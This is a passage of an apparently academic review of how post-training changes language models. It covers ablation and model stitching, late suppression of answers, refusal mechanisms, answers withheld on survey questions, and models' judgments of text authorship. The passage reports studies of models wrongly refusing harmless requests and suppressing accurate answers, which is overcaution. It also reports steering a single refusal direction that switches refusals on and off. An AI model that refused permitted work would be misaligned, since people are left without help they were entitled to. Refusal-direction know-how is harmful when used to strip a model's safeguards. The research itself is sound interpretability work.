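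A related method, ablation, sets a component's activation to zero or to an average value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this can reverse and amplify a signal instead of just removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 8, favours neither verdict. Setting the activation to 6 on the true statement reverses the signal, and setting it to 0 reverses it at four times its normal strength. Other components may then respond to this reversal, and experimenters can mistake their response for compensation by the network.

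Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. In a 32-layer model, for example, the base version could process the prompt through layer 20, and layers 21 to 32 of the tuned version could turn the resulting states into an output. If this hybrid refuses, the tuned upper layers can produce a refusal from the base model's states. The reverse hybrid, with tuned layers below and base layers above, tests more directly whether representations stay intact. If it gives the answer that tuning displaced, the tuned lower layers still provide the information that the base model's upper layers use to produce that answer.

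When researchers build a hybrid from the tuned model's lower layers and the base model's upper layers, the result depends on where they join the two. If they join them at layer 2, the base model does nearly all the computation, so a correct answer would not show that the tuned model had computed it. A hybrid's failure to answer is also ambiguous, because post-training may have changed the format of the information without removing it. Researchers can train a connecting layer to translate between the formats, but that layer may learn part of the task itself, as a probe can. Before they interpret a hybrid's behaviour on refused prompts, they need to check that it responds normally to ordinary prompts.

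### Late suppression without refusal training

Measuring only the tuned model can't show that post-training caused a diversion, however accurate the measurement is. Suppose the correct answer's probability falls from 0.60 in a late layer of the tuned model to 0.20 in its output. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.25 between the same points in the base model, most of the drop was there before post-training.

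Datta and colleagues tested letter counting in six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and in their instruction-tuned versions. On 10,000 prompts where the correct count was 1, 2 or 3, the base models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. But probes recovered the count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, on words they had not seen in training. At the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% in the one model tested there. Some of the information had therefore become harder to extract before the final layers could suppress anything.

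The logit lens results suggested that suppression occurs in the last two layers. In the base model Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the final layer's attention widened the gap between the chosen answer and the correct one by about 9 percentage points, and its feed-forward network added another 8. In the base model Llama-3.2-3B, the final feed-forward network accounted for almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points. The tuned and larger versions showed very similar patterns. The tuned models' accuracy was still only around 40%.

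These figures come from about 100 prompts per model, all answered wrongly. This selection weakens the evidence for a suppressed answer. If both answers are improbable in the early layers, the gap between them starts near zero. It must end above zero because the model chose the wrong answer, so some layer must widen it even if the model never favoured the correct count. Patching gives some independent support for suppression, since one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer had a restoration score of around −10 to −15%. However, the pattern also appears in base models, so finding it in a tuned model is not evidence that tuning diverted the answer.

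Ahmad and colleagues asked four tuned models whether statements were true or false and found neurons that consistently pushed against the correct verdict. They then tested the corresponding base models on the same statements, using only pairs of true and false statements that both versions judged correctly. The table shows how much three neurons contributed to the margin between correct and incorrect verdicts, in logits summed over each pair.

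| Neuron | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 38, neuron 7088 | −1.02 | −2.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −4.91 | −5.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 27, neuron 4228 | −2.95 | −1.71 |

All three neurons already opposed the correct answer before post-training, which strengthened the effect in two and weakened it in the third. In Llama-3-8B, two other neurons opposed the verdict clearly only in the tuned version, so post-training can also make such opposition clearer. None of these neurons overturned an answer in these tests, because the experimenters had excluded cases the model got wrong.

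Suppression can also help a model answer correctly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters through ordinary language-model training and found an attention head in each that learned to suppress a competing token. Replacing the head in the fully trained models reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.59 to 2.66 logits. A component that suppresses a token late in the network may therefore be correcting an earlier prediction.

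An instruction in the prompt can have a similar effect to refusal training. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. For prompts in the 0.8-and-above group where the model's most likely answer obeyed the instruction, the logit lens showed the forbidden word's probability peaking around layer 25 (the last layer is 27) and then falling to 0.22, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

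Rana also patched states from runs without the instruction into runs with it, at the position where the answer begins. When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the state after layer 27 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38 on average. This increase is the instruction's whole effect, because the model computes its output directly from that state. Replacing the state after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers could still attend to the instruction at earlier positions and evidently reapplied most of the suppression.

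The "baseline" in Rana's study is the same tuned model without the instruction, and the study did not test a base model. The experiment therefore shows late suppression of a correct answer in a harmless task, but it can't show whether pretraining or post-training produced the mechanism.

### What a convincing demonstration of diversion needs

1. **A displaced answer fixed in advance.** The model's own base checkpoint makes the answer probable in the same context, and the tuned model prefers another token. Researchers check both models with and without the chat template.
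2. **A readout with controls.** The answer appears in the tuned model's states more often than wrong answers and unrelated tokens do, at a threshold chosen beforehand. The test includes prompts that the model answers normally.
3. **An intervention that doesn't supply the answer.** Removing or replacing the suspected cause brings the answer back. Changes of the same size in random directions do not, and performance on other tasks stays intact.
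4. **The same measurements on the base model.** The suppression is absent there or clearly weaker, so post-training accounts for the difference.

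## Refusal: what the network adds and what remains beneath it

A model may refuse because it has not computed an answer, or because it has computed one but later parts of the network make an apology the more likely output. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to measure separately what post-training adds and what it leaves in place. There is strong evidence, from many pairs of base and tuned models, that post-training adds a refusal signal. The evidence that a model still computes a good answer when it refuses is weaker and comes mainly from one study of survey questions.

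### Recognizing harm and writing a refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, examined the updates that attention and the feed-forward networks (MLPs) add to the residual stream in 18 pairs of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single update, which measures recognition. To measure how much an update favours refusal, they chose a set R of words typical of refusals and a set C of words typical of compliance, and applied the logit lens to the residual stream before and after the update. The refusal evidence in a state h is

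RES(h) = ln Σ_{r in R} exp(z_r) − ln Σ_{c in C} exp(z_c)

where z is the logit of each word. This is the logarithm of the odds that the next token would come from R and not from C. An update's refusal writing is the change it makes to RES. Weng and colleagues averaged this change over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so an update that favours refusal equally on every prompt scores zero.

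Suppose each set contains one word, so RES is the difference between two logits. A feed-forward update raises RES from −1 to 1 on a harmful prompt and from −4 to −3.5 on a harmless one. The update adds 2 units of refusal evidence on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one, so its harm-selective writing is the difference, 1.5.

Harmfulness was easier to read from attention updates than from feed-forward updates in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Adding the early attention updates to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, while adding the feed-forward updates made almost no difference. Post-training did not systematically improve recognition in either kind of update, so the base models' states already carried the distinction. However, *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a probe can score well on familiar data by relying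 on surface wording, and finds that categories of harm do not share a single direction. Weng and colleagues matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one, which makes reliance on wording less likely but does not prove that the probes detect harm itself.

Post-training did change refusal writing. Summed over all layers, the harm-selective writing of the feed-forward networks rose in all 18 pairs, while that of attention rose in 12. Negative contributions from feed-forward layers cancelled 78% of the positive ones in base models, compared with 32% in tuned models. To check whether the increase was specific to refusal words, Weng and colleagues compared them with 16 control sets. The feed-forward layers' positive writing was 1.10 times as large for refusal words as for the controls before post-training and 4.20 times after it.

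In this main comparison, only the tuned models received chat templates, so the format could explain part of the increase. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text. The text ended with "Assistant response:", and they took every measurement at the final colon.

| Model pair | Feed-forward writing, base | Feed-forward writing, tuned | Share in last quarter of layers, base | Share in last quarter of layers, tuned |
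|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Every prompt ends with the same token, so harmful and harmless prompts start from the same vector at that position. The harm-selective writing summed over all attention and feed-forward updates therefore equals the whole difference in refusal evidence between them at the output. This sum is 1.1 in the Llama base model, which triples the odds of a refusal word relative to a compliance word, and 6.2 in the tuned version, which multiplies those odds by nearly 500. How the total divides among layers is less certain, because it depends on logit-lens readings of intermediate states.

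Feed-forward writing increased in all six pairs, but by very different amounts. In Qwen3.5-9B it rose by only 0.4, and the Qwen2.5-7B base model already wrote slightly more than the tuned Gemma-2-9B. With chat templates, the median share of positive writing in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64% after post-training, but on identical text that share rose in only two of the six pairs. The control therefore supports the claim that post-training strengthens refusal writing, but whether the writing moves into late layers depends on the format. The template also affects the amount of writing. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B wrote 12.3 units with its chat template, about twice as much as without it.

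The choice of words could also affect the result, so Weng and colleagues tried three other ways of choosing them on three models. Two of these used words from each model's own answers to a separate set of prompts. Feed-forward writing was higher in the tuned model than in its base model in all 12 combinations of model and word set, and it exceeded attention writing in 11.

Weng and colleagues tested whether the recognition in attention feeds the writing in the feed-forward layers. They took 100 pairs of matched prompts and copied attention updates at a few selected layers from the harmful prompt's run into the harmless prompt's run. In Qwen3-8B, this raised refusals of the harmless requests from 11 to 39. When they also reset selected later feed-forward updates to their original values, refusals fell back to 14. In Gemma-4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58 and fell back to 16. In Qwen3.5-9B,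 however, copying the attention updates did not increase refusals.

A separate test on three models compared feed-forward and attention updates at the same later layers. Resetting the feed-forward updates removed 27% to 83% of the effect on refusal evidence, while resetting the attention updates removed at most 19% and increased the effect in two of the models. Resetting randomly chosen later feed-forward layers also removed much of the effect, so no small group of layers seems to produce all of it.

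In six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but feed-forward refusal writing stayed weak until the position just before the visible answer, where its median reached 16.8. With reasoning turned off, the median at that position was 13.9. This timing fits the other evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening words of an answer. However, it may partly result from the measure itself, which tracks words typical of refusing and complying. A model is unlikely to write those words halfway through its reasoning, whether it goes on to refuse or comply.

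### Harm and refusal have separate representations

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This direction could represent harm or only the act of refusing. Harm and refusal nearly always coincide when a model behaves as intended, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the two possibilities using the model's mistakes in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

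Researchers compared a model's internal states on requests it had handled correctly with its states on harmful requests it had accepted and harmless requests it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so the state for a harmless request that the model went on to refuse resembled those for other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, the states grouped by whether the model refused, and the state for the same request resembled those for other refused requests.

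The grouping by behaviour could also arise if the model came to represent the request as harmful between the two positions and refused for that reason. To test this, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not, so that a judgment of harm would call for an agreeable word and not a refusal. When they steered the model along the direction for harm, its reply changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they steered it along the refusal direction, it generally still replied "No", although the same steering could make it refuse the request when no question followed.

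This is fairly direct evidence that a model that wrongly refuses a harmless request still represents the request as harmless. It does not show that the model has also computed the answer, since a model can represent a question about medicine as harmless without having worked out what the medicine does. Models also have some access to their own refusal behaviour, since *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) found that four large models predicted their refusals well, except on borderline requests.

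*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the direction for harm varies with the type of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform. This would fit a network that recognizes many kinds of harm and responds to them all in one way. But the experiments covered only tuned models, so they can't show which representation existed before post-training. Weng and colleagues' probes of base models are better evidence that recognition of harm came first.

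### Base models also refuse

Base models also refuse some harmful requests before any post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their tuned versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the tuned models 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless requests. When a base model already refuses a request, the tuned model's refusal is not a diversion, because the base computation supported it. The averages imply that for at least 42% of the harmful requests, on average, the tuned model refused and its base model did not.

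Part of the base models' refusal rate may come from assistant-like text in their pretraining data. Two of the three, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may include its refusals. Commenters on the work also said that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the later Qwen2 models trained on synthetic text and instruction data, as Qwen 1.5 may have done too. Both base models' refusals closely resembled those of a chat model, and the same refusal direction controlled them before and after post-training.

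LLaMA 1 7B is a cleaner test because its web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its tuned version included long moral explanations. The base model also sometimes just repeated the instruction. Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only marked the user's and assistant's turns. It refused all of them when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were statements that the model could not understand or perform the task.

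Exact refusal rates for base models therefore mean little, since small changes to the prompt can alter them greatly. The scoring also counted only answers that opened with common refusal phrases, so it probably missed some refusals worded differently. The results do show that text in which an assistant declines a harmful request is a plausible continuation for a base model. Post-training raises the probability of refusals the base model can already produce, which agrees with the positive refusal writing in five of the six base models tested on identical text.

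### Answers withheld on survey questions

Opinion surveys are a better test than harmful requests of whether an answer remains beneath a refusal, because they provide reference answers, which harmful requests usually lack. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and compared the results with 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Three were base models and 23 had some post-training. The researchers classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive, the last group covering topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

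Zahraei and colleagues asked each model to answer by choosing a number on a scale, in its own voice, as an imagined citizen of a country, or as an observer saying how an average citizen would respond. If a model refused, they took the logits for its first output token, kept only those for the valid numbers, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1.

Here is an invented case with a four-point scale, in which "I" opens the refusal:

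| | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.900 |
| After rescaling | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | removed |

The expected value of the rescaled distribution is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 + 0.30 × 4, or 3.05. The score compares this value ŷ with the average human response y:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (highest option − lowest option)

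If people in that country average 3.0, the withheld distribution scores 0.98. A model that openly answered "2" would score 0.67.

On the sensitive questions, the withheld distributions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave. This pattern appeared in 19 of the 23 tuned models and in none of the three base models. The whole withheld distribution was also closer to the spread of human responses, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.259, compared with 0.320 for the answers given. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning that the model has already formed an accurate distribution and a safety-trained gate blocks it at the output.

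They also followed OLMo-32B through its stages of training, asking it to answer as an imagined citizen in English.

| Stage | Refusal rate on sensitive questions | Score of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| SFT | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.186 | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

From SFT to the final model, refusals almost quadrupled while the accuracy of the remaining answers did not fall. A gate at the output would produce this pattern, but the accuracy figures cover only the questions that the model still answered. If later training made the model refuse the questions it handled worst, average accuracy could hold steady even if the model's representation of those questions got worse. For the smaller OLMo-7B, accuracy still improved over training when the comparison was limited to cases that all four versions had answered. That rules out this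 kind of selection for the answered cases, but it does not cover the refused ones. The base model also refused more than twice as often as the SFT model, so refusals did not simply accumulate from zero.

Post-training does not always make a model refuse such questions. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than benign ones, and it scored 0.756 when answering as an observer, the highest score in the study.

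### How well the evidence supports a veto

The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The two figures also cover different cases, since models refuse some questions for some countries and answer others. When Zahraei and colleagues compared refused and answered cases within each of the 29 questions, using expected values for both, the gap was 0.025 (p = 0.025).

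Pairing by question does not control for the mix of countries. Models were most accurate on sensitive questions about Palestine (0.73) and least accurate on those about Algeria (0.53), and they also refused questions about Palestine most often. Zahraei and colleagues regard the combination of high accuracy and frequent refusal for Palestine as a sign of the veto, but this combination could also produce the gap without a veto. For example, a model might have an accuracy of 0.73 for one country and 0.53 for another, whether or not it refuses, and refuse 35% of the time for the first and 15% for the second. Its accuracy would then average 0.67 on refused cases and 0.62 on answered ones. That gap is twice the one in the study, although refusal is unrelated to accuracy within either country.

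A flat distribution can also score well without reflecting any knowledge. If a model gives all four options the same probability, its expected value is 2.5, which scores 0.83 against a human average of 3.0. A confident "2" or "4" scores only 0.67. If models' distributions are flatter when they refuse, their scores could improve for this reason alone. The Jensen–Shannon comparison has the same weakness, because human responses usually cover several options. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a general fault in the measurement would not affect only the sensitive questions, and they found no significant positive gap on benign or moderate ones. But the flatness of the distributions and the mix of countries could both differ between these sets of questions.

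The average gap fell to zero on a larger set of questions. To check their choice of 29, the researchers had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity and took the top 222, which included the original 29. If each question counts equally, the other 193 must have had an average gap of about −0.004. The difference in Jensen–Shannon divergence remained but fell by more than half, from 0.061 to 0.028. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the veto applies only to the narrow topics that safety training targets. That is plausible, but the researchers chose the original 29 themselves, and an effect that appears in a small set and vanishes in a larger one could also be partly chance. The number of models that show the pattern also depends on the measure. By Jensen–Shannon divergence, only 11 of the 17 instruction-tuned models with enough refusals showed it on the original questions,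 and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in six.

The measure works only for populations of questions, so the researchers draw no conclusions from the score of any single question. When they reversed the option labels for one model, Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scores on individual questions changed by 0.147 on average, about six times the size of the gap. They describe these changes as noise in both directions, but the net effect was an average increase of 0.070. In answered cases, the most likely number in the first-token distribution matched the model's actual answer 92.5% of the time, which supports the method for those cases, but refusals contain no answer to check against.

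Errors in identifying refusals do not seem to explain the gap. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, often after a disclaimer. Excluding such cases raised the gap from 0.025 to 0.030.

The withheld distributions may reflect what people in the region tend to think, with little that is specific to the country in the prompt. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether a model's distribution for one country favoured the majority opinion there more than the majority opinions of other countries. For most models, it did so only slightly or not at all.

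The researchers also ran a stronger kind of test by intervening on the models' states. In a Llama model, changing the strength of the refusal direction moved the refusal rate on 20 questions from 0% to 100%. But the model refused only 15% of these questions without intervention, so only three refusals could be used to test whether a hidden answer would emerge. In Tulu-3-8B-DPO, the researchers copied states from a run about a country for which the model answered into a run about one for which it refused. This turned refusals into answers in 42 of 48 cases, while the reverse turned answers into refusals in only 7. All 48 cases came from eight questions. The copied states could also carry over the other country's answer, and the researchers counted any answer, whether or not it was right for the country in the prompt. These tests show that refusal can change without retraining the model, but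 they are weaker evidence that refusal had hidden an accurate answer.

The evidence about the training stage is also incomplete. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on Tulu-3-8B, Zahraei and colleagues found a feature that was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions and no benign ones. It was already present after DPO, and they suggest that DPO installed it. However, they did not report the same test on the SFT version, so the feature could have appeared earlier. Removing it raised the model's predicted number on sensitive questions in 16 of 30 separately trained autoencoders, and similar features had no reliable effect in OLMo or Llama.

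Probing seven tuned models across layers did not settle whether post-training damages the representation itself. In layers 2 and 3, the probes found a weak signal of differences between countries, explaining 6% to 14% of the variation. In layers 28 to 32 this measure was negative, which the researchers interpret as an inversion of the earlier signal. But a negative value means only that a probe predicted worse than a constant guess, which can also happen when a probe overfits and the signal has become hard to read. The researchers did not probe any base model, so the loss may have nothing to do with post-training. In an appendix, they accept that their evidence is consistent with both a gate at the output and partial erasure.

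The survey study also provides limited evidence about diversion because it lacks a matched base model. Removing the refusal token and rescaling the rest is the same operation that recovers a reference model's preferences after ideal KL-regularized training, so one could compare a tuned model's withheld distribution with its own base model's distribution on the same question. Zahraei and colleagues instead compared it with human surveys. Base models scored only about 0.48 on sensitive questions, well below the tuned models' withheld distributions. The withheld distributions are therefore unlikely to be answers preserved from pretraining. Earlier post-training may have improved them before later post-training stopped the models from expressing them.

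### Suppressed answers and wrong representations

Zahraei and colleagues separate suppressed answers, where the model refuses although its distribution is reasonably accurate, from wrong representations, where it answers readily but the answer differs from the survey. A change to the prompt might release a suppressed answer, while a wrong representation would need different training. Of the 29 sensitive questions, they classify 11 as suppressed and 9 as wrong, and consider the other 9 accurate and rarely refused.

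The sorting uses the refusal rate and the accuracy of the answers models gave when they did not refuse. It leaves out the withheld distributions because they are too unstable for single questions. A statistical clustering method recovered the division between high and low refusal without a manual cutoff, but the researchers set the boundary between accurate and wrong answers themselves.

The averages by topic support only part of their interpretation.

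| Topic | Score when answered | Refusal rate | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence | 0.84 | 27% | 3 |
| Other | 0.79 | 35% | 4 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 0.69 | 7% | 3 |
| Religious tolerance | 0.67 | 21% | 6 |
| Gender equality | 0.58 | 22% | 8 |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.58 | 42% | 3 |
| Social stigma | 0.48 | 12% | 2 |

Questions on LGBTQ+ topics and on gender equality have the same score when answered, 0.58, and differ only in how often models refuse them. Zahraei and colleagues nevertheless treat the LGBTQ+ questions as typical of suppression, because models refuse them often but are "reasonably accurate" when they answer, and the gender equality questions as typical of wrong representation. The questions on domestic violence fit the idea of suppression better, since models refuse more than a quarter of the time and answer accurately otherwise. A question can also have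 both problems, with a refusal on top of a poor representation, and sorting questions into two kinds of failure hides such cases.

The strongest support for the split is a confirmed prediction. If asking for an observer's view releases accurate answers that the model would otherwise withhold, the refusals that remain should be less accurate than the answers given. This reversal occurred on the sensitive questions but not on the others. Across all models, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% when the model was asked to speak as a citizen to 17.6% when it was asked to speak as an observer. For example, OLMo-7B-DPO refused to say, as a Jordanian, whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Asked how an average Jordanian would respond, it chose 3, matching the survey average of 3.0. Base models gained almost nothing from the switch to an observer's view.

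Answering as an observer is a different task, because the model reports an opinion without adopting it. That task could be easier for a model even if nothing had blocked its first answer. The change moved the answers closer to each country's average opinion, but they captured less of the disagreement within each country, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human responses rose from 0.435 to 0.451.

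## Judgments that a model represents but answers wrongly

Laubrock tested more directly than the survey study whether post-training changes what a model represents or how the model uses it to answer. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, so every answer was either right or wrong. The base and tuned versions of each model received identical prompts. Probes could separate the two kinds of text using the models' internal states, but the models' answers separated them poorly, and on average post-training made the answers worse. In a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models got wrong.

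### Sensitivity and criterion

A model that answers "human" to every text may be unable to tell the two kinds apart, or it may tell them apart but lean too far towards "human". Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception and judgment, measures these two things separately. Treat AI texts as the signal, and let H be the share of AI texts that the model calls AI and F the share of human texts that it calls AI. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then

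d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

| Judge | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 16% | 2% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 31% | 69% | −1.0 | 0.0 |

A and B separate the texts equally well, although B rarely answers "AI". C has no bias towards either answer but does worse than chance.

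Many models give the same answer to almost every text, so H and F provide little information. Laubrock therefore computed d′ from a graded score for each text, the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). The AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that an AI text scores higher than a human one, and d′ = √2 z(AUC). A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of −1 to 0.24.

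Suppose two AI texts score −3.0 and −2.5, and two human texts score −2.0 and −1.0. All four scores are below zero, so the model answers "human" every time. Adding 2.25 to each score would remove the bias, but the model would then label all four texts wrongly. Adding any other constant wouldn't fix this, because the order of the scores would stay the same. A bias towards one answer therefore can't produce a d′ reliably below zero. Something typical of human texts must be raising the score for "AI".

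A bias towards one answer can still explain many cases where a probe does better than a model's answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions, and half of those answers were wrong. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUC of 0.887. On average, this difference was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to "NO". Moving that point raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The base version of the model also leaned strongly towards "YES", so post-training had not created the bias.

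Authorship judgments can show the same pattern. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reported that Llama-2-13B-Chat leaned heavily towards "no" when asked whether an AI had written a text. When the experimenters asked instead whether a human had written it, the model's scores ranked the texts with an AUC of about 0.81. In Laubrock's results, by contrast, several models ranked the texts in the wrong order.

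### Authorship is easy to decode and hard to elicit

The six base models have 4 to 12 billion parameters. Two are different sizes of Gemma 3, which Laubrock counts as separate families, and the others are Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. All six and their tuned versions judged three sets of texts:

- **Chat messages.** Students wrote 61 for the study and never published them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote 239 more, with instructions to sound like a private group chat. Laubrock cut each message to its first 25 words.
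- **Newspaper segments.** There were 103 from 14 articles, 38 by a local journalist and 65 by GPT-5.4.
- **Textbook summaries.** Each of 119 chapters had one human summary and one by ChatGPT.

Laubrock also queried the tuned models in their chat templates, but the comparisons here use the same plain-text prompt for both versions. Each model judged each text twice, once with each order of the two possible answers, and Laubrock averaged the scores. The table shows d′ for the probes and for the models' answers before and after post-training.

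| | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, median | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
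| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The probes came close to 3.73, the highest d′ possible on the textbook set. With shuffled labels they fell to chance, so they had not just memorized the texts. But classifiers using only word frequencies did at least as well, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two sets. A probe on the average of the text's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. The information that the model did not use in its answers was therefore mostly ordinary vocabulary and style.

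The probe results are limited evidence that the models represent authorship, because a probe learns from labels which features go with AI writing in a particular set of texts, while a model that receives only the question has no such labels. The model could represent every relevant feature of style without representing which features indicate an AI author. The probes also transferred poorly between text types. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, they ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. Probes trained on the chats worked weakly on the newspaper segments, with median values between 0.37 and 0.87. A model that applied the same criteria for AI style to every text could therefore classify newspaper segments correctly and chats incorrectly, even if its answers accurately reflected its internal signals.

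Results with labelled examples in the prompt partly support this explanation. Sixteen examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, so the models could use the relevant features once the prompt showed which label went with them. But in all five comparisons where Laubrock tested both versions with 16 examples, the tuned model remained less sensitive than its base model.

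On the chats, most tuned models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of an AI author, but long words and adjectives were more common in the students' messages. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned a stereotype of AI writing that fitted older assistants. The data can't be used to test this, and Qwen3 already weighted these features in the wrong direction before post-training.

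Post-training can help with a related task, recognizing one's own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed models one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. The tuned model distinguished its own texts from human ones in three of four datasets, with accuracies of 57% to 66%, while the base model stayed at chance in all four. When the base model saw two texts side by side, it detected a useful difference in length but tended to attribute the longer text to someone else, although its own texts were the longer ones.

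Large commercial models also missed AI texts in Laubrock's pilot work. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI. Their confidence ratings still ranked the messages at or above chance, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4 and 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. For these two models, a bias towards answering "human" explains more of the failure than an inverted ranking does.

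### Post-training lowers sensitivity on average

The tuned model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of the 18 comparisons. d′ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A fall of that size would lower the AUC of a model at chance from 0.50 to about 0.41.

Only some of these cases are diversion, meaning the loss of a correct answer that the base model supported, because most base models had little sensitivity to lose. The clearest case is Gemma 3 12B on the textbook summaries, where an AI summary scored above a human one in about 88% of pairs before post-training and 68% after it. Qwen3 on the same summaries and OLMo 3 on the newspaper segments both fell from clearly above chance to near chance.

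The average decrease is more reliable than the individual results. The decrease averaged 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showed a decrease with all three. Six individual decreases remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but three of these disappeared or reversed with another wording.

Users would often not notice the change, because in 23 of the 36 base and tuned conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The order of the two options could affect the answer far more than the text did. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chats as AI with one order and none with the other. The decline is not confined to models whose answers rarely vary, since d′ also fell by 0.45 to 0.95 in the three comparisons where both versions gave varied answers.

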